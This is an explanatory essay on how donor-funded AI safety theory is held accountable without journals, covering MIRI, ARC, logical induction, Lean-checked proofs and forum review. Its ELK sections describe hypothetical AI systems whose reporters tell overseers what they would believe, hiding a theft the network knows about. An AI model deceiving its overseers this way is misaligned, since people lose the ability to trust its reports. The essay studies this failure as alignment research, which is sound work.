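# Accountability and drift in mission-funded AI safety research that does not depend on publication

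## What peer review and citation do, and which safety research goes without them

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's, from doing serious harm. Companies, universities and governments pay for much of it. Donors and foundations pay for another part, called mission-funded research, because they want particular problems solved, and they do not require the researchers to publish papers. Some publish anyway, but their salaries do not depend on it. A mathematician funded this way can spend three years looking for the right definition of a concept without writing an article that a journal would accept.

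That freedom suits slow and unfashionable problems, but it also removes the usual ways outsiders find out whether research is any good. What has to replace them depends on what journals and citations were doing.

### Five jobs that publication does

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who look for mistakes and advise whether to publish it. Citation comes later, when other authors name the work they relied on.

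Referees check correctness only partly. They have limited time, are usually unpaid, and seldom rerun experiments. In a long proof, they may follow the outline and trust the rest. Some errors get published, and often nobody notices them until someone tries to use the result. Referees and editors also judge whether a result is important, and citations give further evidence of this over the following years. Both measures of importance are rough. Two referees can disagree completely about the same manuscript, and citation counts depend on how many people work in a field, so even an excellent paper on a question that ten people study will not be cited a thousand times.

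Conference deadlines also force researchers to turn half-formed ideas into claims that other people can challenge, but they encourage researchers to split their work into small papers and avoid questions that take five years. Hiring committees and grant panels use the resulting lists of papers to rank people whose work they have no time to read, which encourages researchers to choose projects that will improve their lists. Publication also lets strangers build on the work. A student can use a paper's definitions and extend its theorem, although the paper will probably leave out failed attempts that the student could then spend a year repeating.

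A funder can keep one of these jobs while dropping the others. MATS, a ten-week fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, keeps the deadline. Fellows on its theory track must produce a paper, a report or a formal result by the end, though MATS expects many of them to go on refining it afterwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) keeps expert review, but in its Alignment Project, a grant programme, outside experts assess the proposals before any research happens, as UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains.

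### Two research agendas

A research agenda is a set of linked problems that a group works on for years, with an argument for why solving them would help. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the main part of this agenda "highly reliable agent design".

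One of its problems is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. For example, arithmetic determines whether the digit of π in position 10^100 is a 7, but nobody can do the computation, so a sensible person would give the statement a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so anyone who gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1 must give probability 1 to everything that follows from them, however long the proof.

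Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate logical uncertainty with a box that holds an elaborate ball-and-chute machine. Someone may have the complete plan of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing its path takes too long. The standard definition of consistent beliefs in this setting is a probability distribution over complete, contradiction-free theories. A reasoner with limited computing power can only approximate it, by considering any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far and dropping it once a contradiction appears. The definition doesn't specify which distribution to start from. One group of researchers had defined an attractive candidate, but two others then proved that no computation could approximate it.

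Much of the output of agent foundations consists of definitions, sometimes followed by proofs that the definitions cannot work. The argument for its usefulness relies on an analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through a tree of moves. Nobody could build the full tree, but Soares and Fallenstein hold that without that idea it would have been hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program, and they want an equivalent idea for general intelligence.

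The other agenda belongs to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley. ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to answer honestly from the information it has when humans cannot check the answer. For example, a model might detect that a thief has tampered with a security camera but still describe the room as the camera shows it. ARC now approaches the problem through mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a neural network's average output calculated from its weights, without running it on many sampled inputs.

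### How many people do this

Very few, for research that has attracted so much argument.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mostly wrote and organised events. It took its present name in 2013, when, according to Open Philanthropy, it moved to full-time technical research. It has since shifted mainly to communications and governance, and MIRI (2025) says it still does a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and budgeted roughly $8 million for 2026. In spring 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people, four of them titled simply "Research" or "Researcher".

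Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in 2021. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), which a visitor wrote after two weeks there, ARC had a reputation for being unusually abstract even among safety groups. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. Christiano had returned that year as executive director and expected the group to grow quickly.

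*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best available count of the whole field, lists about 620 full-time staff at 68 active technical AI safety organisations. Three of those organisations work on agent foundations and have eight people in total. Adding the four people listed at ARC makes twelve, or about 2 percent of the technical staff.

The count of twelve is too low. It covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and one commenter objected that it misses academics who do the same work under another label. It also lists MIRI's agent foundations team as closed in 2024, though Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, two of the field's long-standing theorists, were still on MIRI's staff page two years later. Surveys based on written output also miss some work. Arb Research, which compiles an annual review of technical AI safety, admits that its review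 mostly captures work that one could already write a paper on. So there were perhaps several dozen theorists outside the companies in 2025, and the number has probably risen since because funding has grown.

### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes the name change to its growing work with other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

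None of these totals separates theory from other work, but two grants from 2026 suggest that funding for theory is growing. One gave an initial $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The other gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment theory and for experiments held to a similar standard of rigour. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full $160 million would fund MIRI for twenty years at its 2026 budget.

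Other funders are far smaller. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million to AI safety in 2025 across 89 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals without an institution. The same bulletin puts this fund at about $3 million and describes it as in transition, with possible delays in funding. The fund's size and possible delays matter more to a theorist working alone than the largest funder's billion dollars.

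Individual donors still matter. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from roughly 350 people, with $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz personally. Most of this money will pay for MIRI's public and policy work. The Moskovitz gift shows that one fortune can reach a research group either through a foundation's grant investigators or directly from the donor, and outside scrutiny may differ a good deal between the two.

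Governments began funding safety research more recently. The Alignment Project has £27 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and foundations. In its first round it chose 60 projects, in fields from learning theory to economics, from more than 800 applications. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the usual award at £50,000 to £1 million. Many of the recipients are academics, who will presumably keep publishing. Safety researchers therefore depend on journals to different degrees, and the groups that depend on them least are those funded by donations.

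### Why it is hard to tell how the work is going

Engineers can learn that a bridge design is bad when the bridge fails, but theorists of future AI systems lack that kind of correction, partly because the systems may not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein divided the understanding they wanted into two parts: a precise statement of the problem that a safe system must solve, and an explanation of why a particular practical system solves it. They could work on the statement in 2014, but they wrote that the explanation had to wait for practical smarter-than-human systems.

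Research may also show no success until the end. Suppose an agenda has six problems and is useful only once all six are solved. After two solutions there is nothing to deploy, and the work looks much the same to an observer whether the group will solve the rest or get stuck on the fifth. Impossibility proofs are especially hard to score as progress. The proof about starting distributions added knowledge by permanently ruling out one approach, but it left open whether any of the remaining approaches would work.

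Few outsiders are qualified to judge this research. When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, it found only one external reviewer for one of the papers, because hardly anyone had the background. Reviewers are scarce partly because of how such agendas choose their problems. Soares and Fallenstein restricted theirs to "uncrowded" areas, where others were not already working. Funders similarly look for neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem would receive if a given funder or group did not support it. This is a reasonable way to pick problems, but it leaves very few people able to referee the work, and those few tend to know one another. For example, Resolution's founders include members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, so people who recently awarded grants for theory are now funded by one.

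Resolution disputes that theory is the hard case, arguing that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than experimental work that aims for a high score on some metric. The argument has some merit, since a valid proof stays valid and a computer can check it, whereas a model can reach a high score for the wrong reasons. But a checked proof shows only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. It doesn't show whether those assumptions fit any AI system that someone will build, which is what a donor cares about.

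The difficulty also varies between agendas. ARC can test its methods on existing neural networks, and Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) calls its current work a specific and falsifiable bet. If the bet fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months. Researchers working on a theory of ideal reasoning have no comparable date by which they could expect to know that it had failed.

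### Accountability and drift

Accountability here means that someone outside a research group can learn whether the work is going well and act on what they learn. People who can do one often can't do the other. MIRI's 350 donors can stop giving, but hardly any of them could follow a proof about logical uncertainty. A rival theorist may see at once that an approach is hopeless but have no say over its budget.

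Accountability should catch drift, in which an agenda moves away from its stated purpose, or continues without progress, and no result or argument justifies it. The lack of justification matters most. A group has not drifted if it abandons its central problem because somebody proved it unsolvable. But one that works on the same problem for ten years because the grants keep arriving may have drifted, even if its agenda stays the same. An outsider who sees only whether a group changed course cannot tell whether it has drifted.

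Seven practices do some of the work of journals here:

- Researchers attack one another's proposals with counterexamples, and prove what they can.
- Readers criticise work in public on internet forums.
- Funders commission reviews from experts whom they choose.
- Funders back many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to pay for the rest.
- Funders decide whether to renew a grant, and sometimes look back at what earlier ones achieved.
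- Judges award prizes for the best answers to a set question.
- Organisers run contests and score the entries against a measurable target.

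## Checking ideas with counterexamples and proofs

A theory group can test an idea before anyone outside the group reads it, by looking for a case where it fails or by proving that no such case exists. Both tests require no data and little equipment, and both produce written arguments that a trained outsider can follow. ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge shows how much progress a group can make with counterexamples alone.

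### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building that guards a diamond. The building has cameras, and an AI system runs its locks, doors and other devices because there are too many for a person to operate well. The system uses a predictor, a neural network that takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage this model would rate highest.

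This search favours plans whose footage looks good, so a plan that lets a thief take the diamond but puts a convincing picture in front of the camera scores as well as one that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would help against simple tricks, but a more capable system could find plans that get round all of them, leaving the owners in an arms race with their own security system.

The predictor is a better source of information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because of the picture, its internal calculations must take the picture into account. In ELK, "knowing" a fact means roughly that the fact affects the network's calculations and helps it predict correctly. ARC wants to add a reporter, another part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions in English, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

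The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, so human labellers can follow everything that happens, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The owners then hope it will keep answering honestly about plans too complicated for people to follow.

To see how this could go wrong, suppose the predictor calculates probabilities with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Suppose also that people reason with a different, smaller net. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". One reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human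 ones and reads off the answer. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and predicted footage from the predictor's net to work out what a person who had watched that footage would believe.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. Here true(x) is the right answer in situation x, and believed(x) is the answer a person would give after watching the footage. Labellers can only supply believed(x). The training set contains only situations that people understand, where true(x) = believed(x), so a reporter that gives true(x) and one that gives believed(x) both match every label and have the same loss. Their answers differ only in situations where nobody can supply a reliable label.

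| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Obvious theft | "Stolen" | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Theft that no person could detect | No reliable label | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

Labelling mistakes make this problem worse. If a labeller misses a theft in the training data, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss.

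### The builder and the breaker

ARC found this problem through what it calls a game between a builder and a breaker, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training on easy questions. The breaker describes a possible situation, here the two different Bayes nets. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's situation contradicts itself, or that training would pick the good reporter after all. If either argument works, the breaker needs a new situation; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

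To win, the breaker needs a case where the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases don't count, so the players don't have to argue about what knowledge is.

The builder first tries to fix the vault by getting better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, so training should reject it.

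The breaker replies with a more thorough imitator, which simulates a person who checks all hundred weaknesses. In training, this imitator makes no mistakes that the direct translator would avoid, but it fails later, when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder gives people AI assistants that do science and teach them about transistors. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest. But ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault's AI alone, because otherwise people in a hurry would skip it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights little by little to lower its loss, may reach good predictions with much less computation than any process that ends in an explanation. For example, a network that can explain why a protein folds as it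 does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. If the assistants must stay within ARC's limit on computation, the vault's AI could still rely on facts that people have not learned.

The builder could instead search directly for the Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But the best net may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the footage and still not know how to label a theft.

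Better data no longer seems to help here, so the builder adds a penalty to the loss based on the reporter's inner workings. The human simulator contains a whole model of a person, whereas the direct translator only has to translate between two nets, so penalising complexity might favour the translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor's net bigger. This makes the translation more complex without changing the model of a person, until the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, is more complex than the human simulator.

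A cleverer penalty applies to reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its calculation. The predictor must compute that a theft happens before it can compute what the camera shows afterwards, so an honest reporter could answer early. The breaker then imagines a skilled robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. The penalty can therefore lead the reporter to answer "safe" at that point.

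None of the strategies in the report held up against counterexamples, though some came closer than others. One strategy compares the reporter's answers across many similar situations and penalises inconsistency. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, but Christiano and colleagues admit that this objection is far from conclusive.

This record is useful to people outside ARC because it includes the failed attempts that a journal article would leave out, along with the reason each one failed. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* condensed them into a list of nine conditions that any new proposal had to handle, and ARC then paid outsiders for ideas that handled them.

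The record doesn't show how close ARC was to a solution, but the report included forecasts that outsiders can compare with later results, which most theory papers don't. In December 2021, ARC expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of a major advance within a year at 25 percent.

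### Why ARC insists on the worst case

ARC drops a proposal as soon as it finds one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which the proposal fails. The main reason for this strict standard is that a method might work well on systems about as capable as people and then fail soon afterwards, when there is little time to invent another. A method that works whatever a network has learned would avoid this risk.

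The standard also makes the research faster. Christiano's *My research methodology* argues that thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often much quicker than establishing how the algorithm behaves in practice. Theorists can also study very simple imaginary predictors, because a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work on those too. If every method fails, the counterexamples may combine into an explanation of why the problem is impossible, which would also be useful. Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story.

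Theoretical computer scientists routinely judge an algorithm by its worst input, which they can specify exactly, for example by writing down every node and link of a network on which the algorithm runs slowly. A story about a future AI system, by contrast, always leaves something out. Christiano accepts this difference and compares the work to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret and only later turned those stories into definitions.

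One objection is that the bad case may never happen. No real network does all its reasoning in a single Bayes net, and perhaps training on easy questions would always produce an honest reporter. ARC said that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

Its first answer is that counterexamples are meant to screen training strategies. The breaker claims only that nothing in the strategy prevents a reporter from simulating humans, not that a reporter will do so. The more interesting answer is that Christiano doubts a method that fails on a simple reasoner will work on a complicated one. He expects powerful networks to do some things that resemble logical deduction or probabilistic updating, mixed up with much else, and he had not seen any alignment method that works because a network is messy. A bigger network is more likely to have a convenient property in some part, but less likely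 to have it in every part.

This is a reasonable argument for testing simple cases first, but it doesn't justify discarding everything that fails them. Gradient descent could nearly always find the honest reporter over an equally good dishonest one, and whether it does is a factual question about training. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay about the method, similarly complains that repeatedly designing around speculative dangers pushes researchers into a "tiny and contorted" part of the space of solutions, when they could be running experiments to learn which dangers are real. The essay's author replies that the builder can answer a counterexample with such experimental evidence, and that the game also works with probabilities if the builder states which assumption makes the bad case unlikely. Both points seem right to me as far as the rules go, but ARC's worst-case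 version of the game gives the builder no credit for showing that a danger is merely improbable.

Christiano gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter, and he recommended doing theoretical and experimental work at the same time.

Somebody also has to judge whether a failure story is plausible, because the rules of the game don't settle that. Sometimes the breaker's story turns out to be impossible. Christiano once described a predictor that simulates the world atom by atom, then noticed that the simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He found a weaker version of the story that avoided the contradiction, so the counterexample stood. In the discussion below *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story must be before Christiano gives up on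 an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. But Shah also pointed out that people had raised an objection to iterated amplification, one of Christiano's earlier proposals, years before he moved on from it. Christiano explained that he had seen a possible way round the objection. That may well be so, but the method still depends heavily on the judgement of the person who plays both sides.

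ARC's later work still uses worst cases to choose a direction. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If somebody scrambled a neural network this way, nobody could find a hidden danger by studying the finished weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. The researcher also describes an attempt to turn worst-case problems into easier average-case ones, and concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. He calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag", which gives outsiders a definite sign to look for.

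Work on the vault problem has gone less well. ARC's follow-up idea was to detect when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason, such as when the camera shows a diamond because a picture of one is in front of it. The researcher reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside. ARC had promised in the ELK report to treat an idea it could not make precise as a failure to learn from. By that rule this idea has failed so far, although ARC has since found a related goal that a computer can score.

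### Logical induction

A proof covers every case, including those nobody has thought of, but it needs exact definitions. For logical uncertainty, finding the definition was most of the work. Researchers had an attractive starting distribution, but no computation could approximate it, so they lacked a standard that a real reasoner could meet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, supplied one by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market.

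Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 50 percent must buy or sell the share at 50 cents. The reasoner may revise the prices each day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another, and traders try to profit from any price that looks wrong.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on day t, nobody has ruled out that the sentence is false, so the trader could be down 50 cents for each share bought, or at most t/2 dollars. From day t onwards every share is worth $1, so after n days the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss is limited while its profit grows without limit.

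In symbols, let Pₙ(φ) be the price of sentence φ on day n, and let P be the whole sequence P₁, P₂, and so on. Let Dₙ be the set of sentences proved by day n, and let Tᵢ(P) be what the trader buys and sells on day i, including the cash paid or received. A world W assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is still possible on day n if it respects the basic rules of logic (such as making "A and B" true exactly when A and B are both true) and makes everything in Dₙ true. Write W(·) for the value of a trader's holdings in that world. The trader T exploits P if the set

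{ W(T₁(P) + … + Tₙ(P)) : n ≥ 1, W still possible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. The prices P satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. "Efficiently computable" means that the trader can work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The main theorem is that for any such process of proving sentences, there is an algorithm whose prices satisfy the criterion. This wasn't obvious, because sentences can refer to their own prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at or above it would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in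 between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day sets prices at which that trader makes essentially no profitable trade.

Many results follow from the criterion by similar arguments. If the price of a sentence kept swinging forever, a trader could buy low and sell high without limit, so every price must settle down. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the probability that a given digit is a 7 must approach 10 percent, because a trader would exploit any lasting departure from it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from such a reasoner in a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They designed the algorithm to have only two of these properties, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't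 exploit it, and the other ten followed.

That is good evidence about the definition as well as the proof, because a definition rigged to get one desired theorem would be unlikely to yield nine others.

### Correct and relevant

None of this shows that logical induction helps anyone build a safe AI system. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, it doesn't choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They also proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its first million days of prices could be nonsense. The long-run guarantees would still hold, but every real system runs for only a finite number of days.

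The result could still matter if it gave engineers a clear idea of what they are approximating, as Shannon's account of ideal chess did, or showed that some apparent paradoxes about self-trusting machines have a solution. The proof does not establish whether the result matters, so an expert whose review of the paper later changed a funder's mind had to judge that separately.

ELK has the opposite weakness. Its link to danger is easy to see, since every counterexample describes a capable system concealing something that people badly need to know. But one can't verify the counterexamples the way one can verify a theorem. So if a donor asks each group for evidence, one will offer a solid proof with a doubtful application, and the other informal arguments with a plausible application.

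### When AI systems find and check the proofs

Checking correctness used to take a scarce expert several weeks. Software can now do much of that work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. The kernel applies the same check regardless of the author's reputation or the proof's length. *VALG* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on machine learning theory, calls the kernel's result an exact criterion for accepting a completed proof.

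The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) provides an example close to agent foundations. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wanted efficient sequence-prediction methods with a guaranteed limit on their mistakes. She compared two ways of describing a long sequence briefly. One interleaves shorter pieces by taking a letter from each in turn, so that abc, AB and 1234 give aA1bB2c. The other copies letters from evenly spaced earlier positions to evenly spaced later ones. Kosoy had a predictor that does well on sequences with a short copying description and wanted to know whether it must also do well on those with a short interleaving description.

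She had proved that for a sequence of n letters, the copying description is longer by a factor of at most about n^(1/3), and asked whether that was the best possible bound. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, proved that the best possible exponent is 1/4. For a trillion letters, this lowers the maximum factor from around 10,000 to around 1,000, ignoring constants. But Mayer also proved that some sequences come close to the new limit, and a factor of that size is far too large for Kosoy's guarantee to carry over. The result rules out one way of building the predictor she wanted, but another may exist.

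AI agents found the constructions and the proofs. OpenAI's Codex first showed that the factor could grow as fast as n^(1/6) and also found the first upper bound of roughly n^(1/4). Anthropic's Claude Opus then found sequences that nearly reach that bound. Other Claude agents wrote the proofs in Lean, which checked all of the paper's own results except a few comparisons that rely on other people's theorems. The paper still needed review, and Codex audited it in full four times and found errors three times.

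Mayer chose the question and the direction of research, asked for simpler proofs, decided which ones to use, and compared the main formal statements with the printed theorems. This comparison matters because a kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library that AI systems wrote for research in economics and computation, includes an interface for people to make this comparison. They don't have to read the proofs, but they still have to read the definitions. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that tests a proposed definition by trying to prove small facts that should follow from it, which catches some bad definitions automatically.

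Other topics in agent foundations suit the same treatment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, cites work by Duclaux and colleagues that formalizes a theory of cooperation in Lean. In that theory, programs read one another's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the others will too. Formalization can also help a little with relevance, because every assumption has to appear in the code, where a reader can see it and ask whether any real system satisfies it. *VALG* mentions a formal library of standard results in machine learning theory whose construction exposed assumptions and steps that the usual presentations leave out.

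A foundation that could once find only one reviewer for a MIRI paper can now reliably check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. But the number of theorems a group proves is becoming a worse sign of progress, because AI systems can produce correct theorems about almost anything and the scarce skill is choosing which ones are worth proving.

AI systems could try to judge that too. Mayer used some as simulated referees and test readers while revising the paper. But the errors that matter most in conceptual work often lie in unstated assumptions. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the example of a measurement that rests on a wrong assumption the scientists don't realise they are making. A kernel can't check an assumption that isn't written down, and an AI judge would have to notice that it is missing.

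Training such a judge on experts' verdicts would recreate the problem of the vault. A judge that recognises good research and one that predicts expert praise would have the same loss wherever the experts are right. They would give different verdicts on work that experts misjudge, which is where a funder would most need help.

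## Discussion on public forums in place of journals

Theorists often test a new definition or failure story by posting it online for others to criticize. Most of this happens on two connected sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning, AI and many other subjects. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, carries only alignment research and has few members. Some of the discussion also takes place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

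### Publishing first and judging afterwards

Anyone with an account can post on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, the votes add up to a score called karma, and people with more karma can cast stronger votes.

Members of the Alignment Forum can post there directly and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the number of members at 50 to 100. Submissions from non-members wait in a queue. The forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. A rejected post stays on LessWrong, where anyone can read it and its author can keep editing it.

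| | Forums | Typical journal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | Immediate on LessWrong, up to three days for non-members on the Alignment Forum | Months |
| Reviewers | Whoever decides to comment | Specialists whom an editor picks |
| Who sees the criticism | Everyone | Usually the editor and the authors |
| Duty to reply | None | Authors must answer the referees |
| Rejection | Only from the Alignment Forum | Before publication |
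| Serious errors | The author may edit the post, and critics may comment below it | The journal can print a correction or retract the paper |

The Alignment Forum's founders deliberately chose a forum over a journal. They argue in their guide that a journal might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that immediate publication, easy linking and ratings from many readers now suit a young field better. Public criticism also helps donors, because a donor who can't follow a proof can still see whether a respected theorist objected to it and whether the author had an answer.

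But nobody on a forum has to comment. Gordon Seidoh Worley posted a summary of a paper on how to choose safety projects, and could not tell whether readers disagreed with its method, thought it too obvious to discuss or had some other reason for ignoring it. A journal author whose paper gets past the editor can at least expect two people to read it.

The Forum's membership process has also drawn complaints. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher described being refused membership after a long and opaque process. The researcher had co-written a post on the Forum summarising 70 papers, but could not answer comments on it there. Moderators replied that they invite people when they choose to and don't respond to individual applications. By August 2021 the Forum's guide said that people whose posts were promoted could join the discussion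 of their own work. It also said that doing excellent alignment research professionally was not enough for membership, because members act as curators as well as authors.

### The annual review

Karma mostly measures what people thought of a post in the week it appeared. To correct for this, LessWrong runs an annual review, which it calls "kind of like our site's peer review process". The review takes place each winter and covers posts from the previous calendar year, so most have had at least a year to prove useful or become outdated.

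The announcement of the latest round, *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), sets out three stages. Users first vote for posts they consider important, and a post with two positive votes goes forward. A month of written reviews follows, and a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. In the final vote, each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, because each extra unit of strength takes one point more than the last. A voter could give eleven posts a vote of strength 9, or 500 posts a vote of strength 1. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* also invited nominations of outside blog posts and academic preprints that bear on the forums' discussions.

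Most posts never get this second look. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026), users wrote 4,826 posts on all subjects in 2024. Voters nominated 671 of them, 196 received a written review and a positive vote total, and 50 entered the site's permanent "best of" collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The organisers gave special credit to Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician who had asked about copying and interleaving, partly because she reviewed posts of a kind that other reviewers tended to pass over, which suggests that review of such work depends on very few people.

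The delay allows reviewers to say what happened after publication, which a journal referee can't know. In one retrospective among the AI Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, an author reports that a paper's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and that the team gave up interpretability work a few months later. More statements like that would help a funder tell learning from drift.

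The review is weaker as a way of finding mistakes. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that the review selects the best posts and doesn't try to refute any, and proposed an "anti-review" of posts that had been very popular but turned out to be false or badly confused. Another replied that one could compare the most upvoted posts with the review's results to see which had fallen out of favour. That would produce a list of posts but wouldn't explain what was wrong with each one.

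The rules also discourage critics, apparently unintentionally. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review makes the post eligible for a prize they think it doesn't deserve. The site partly offsets this by displaying a critical review alongside a winning post if the review earns at least 10 karma. For example, one of the leading posts in the previous round was about AI control, research on limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, and readers who skim the winners now also see John Wentworth's argument against it. However, a critic still needs approval from the same readers who liked the post, and the organisers weight final votes by each voter's standing on the site.

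### Attempts at formal peer review

*Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (Shimi, Collman and Perret, 2021) describes an attempt to find out what proper peer review of alignment posts would look like. The three planned to review a varied set of posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and turn what they learned into guidelines the Forum might adopt. The LessWrong team supported the project but did not make it official.

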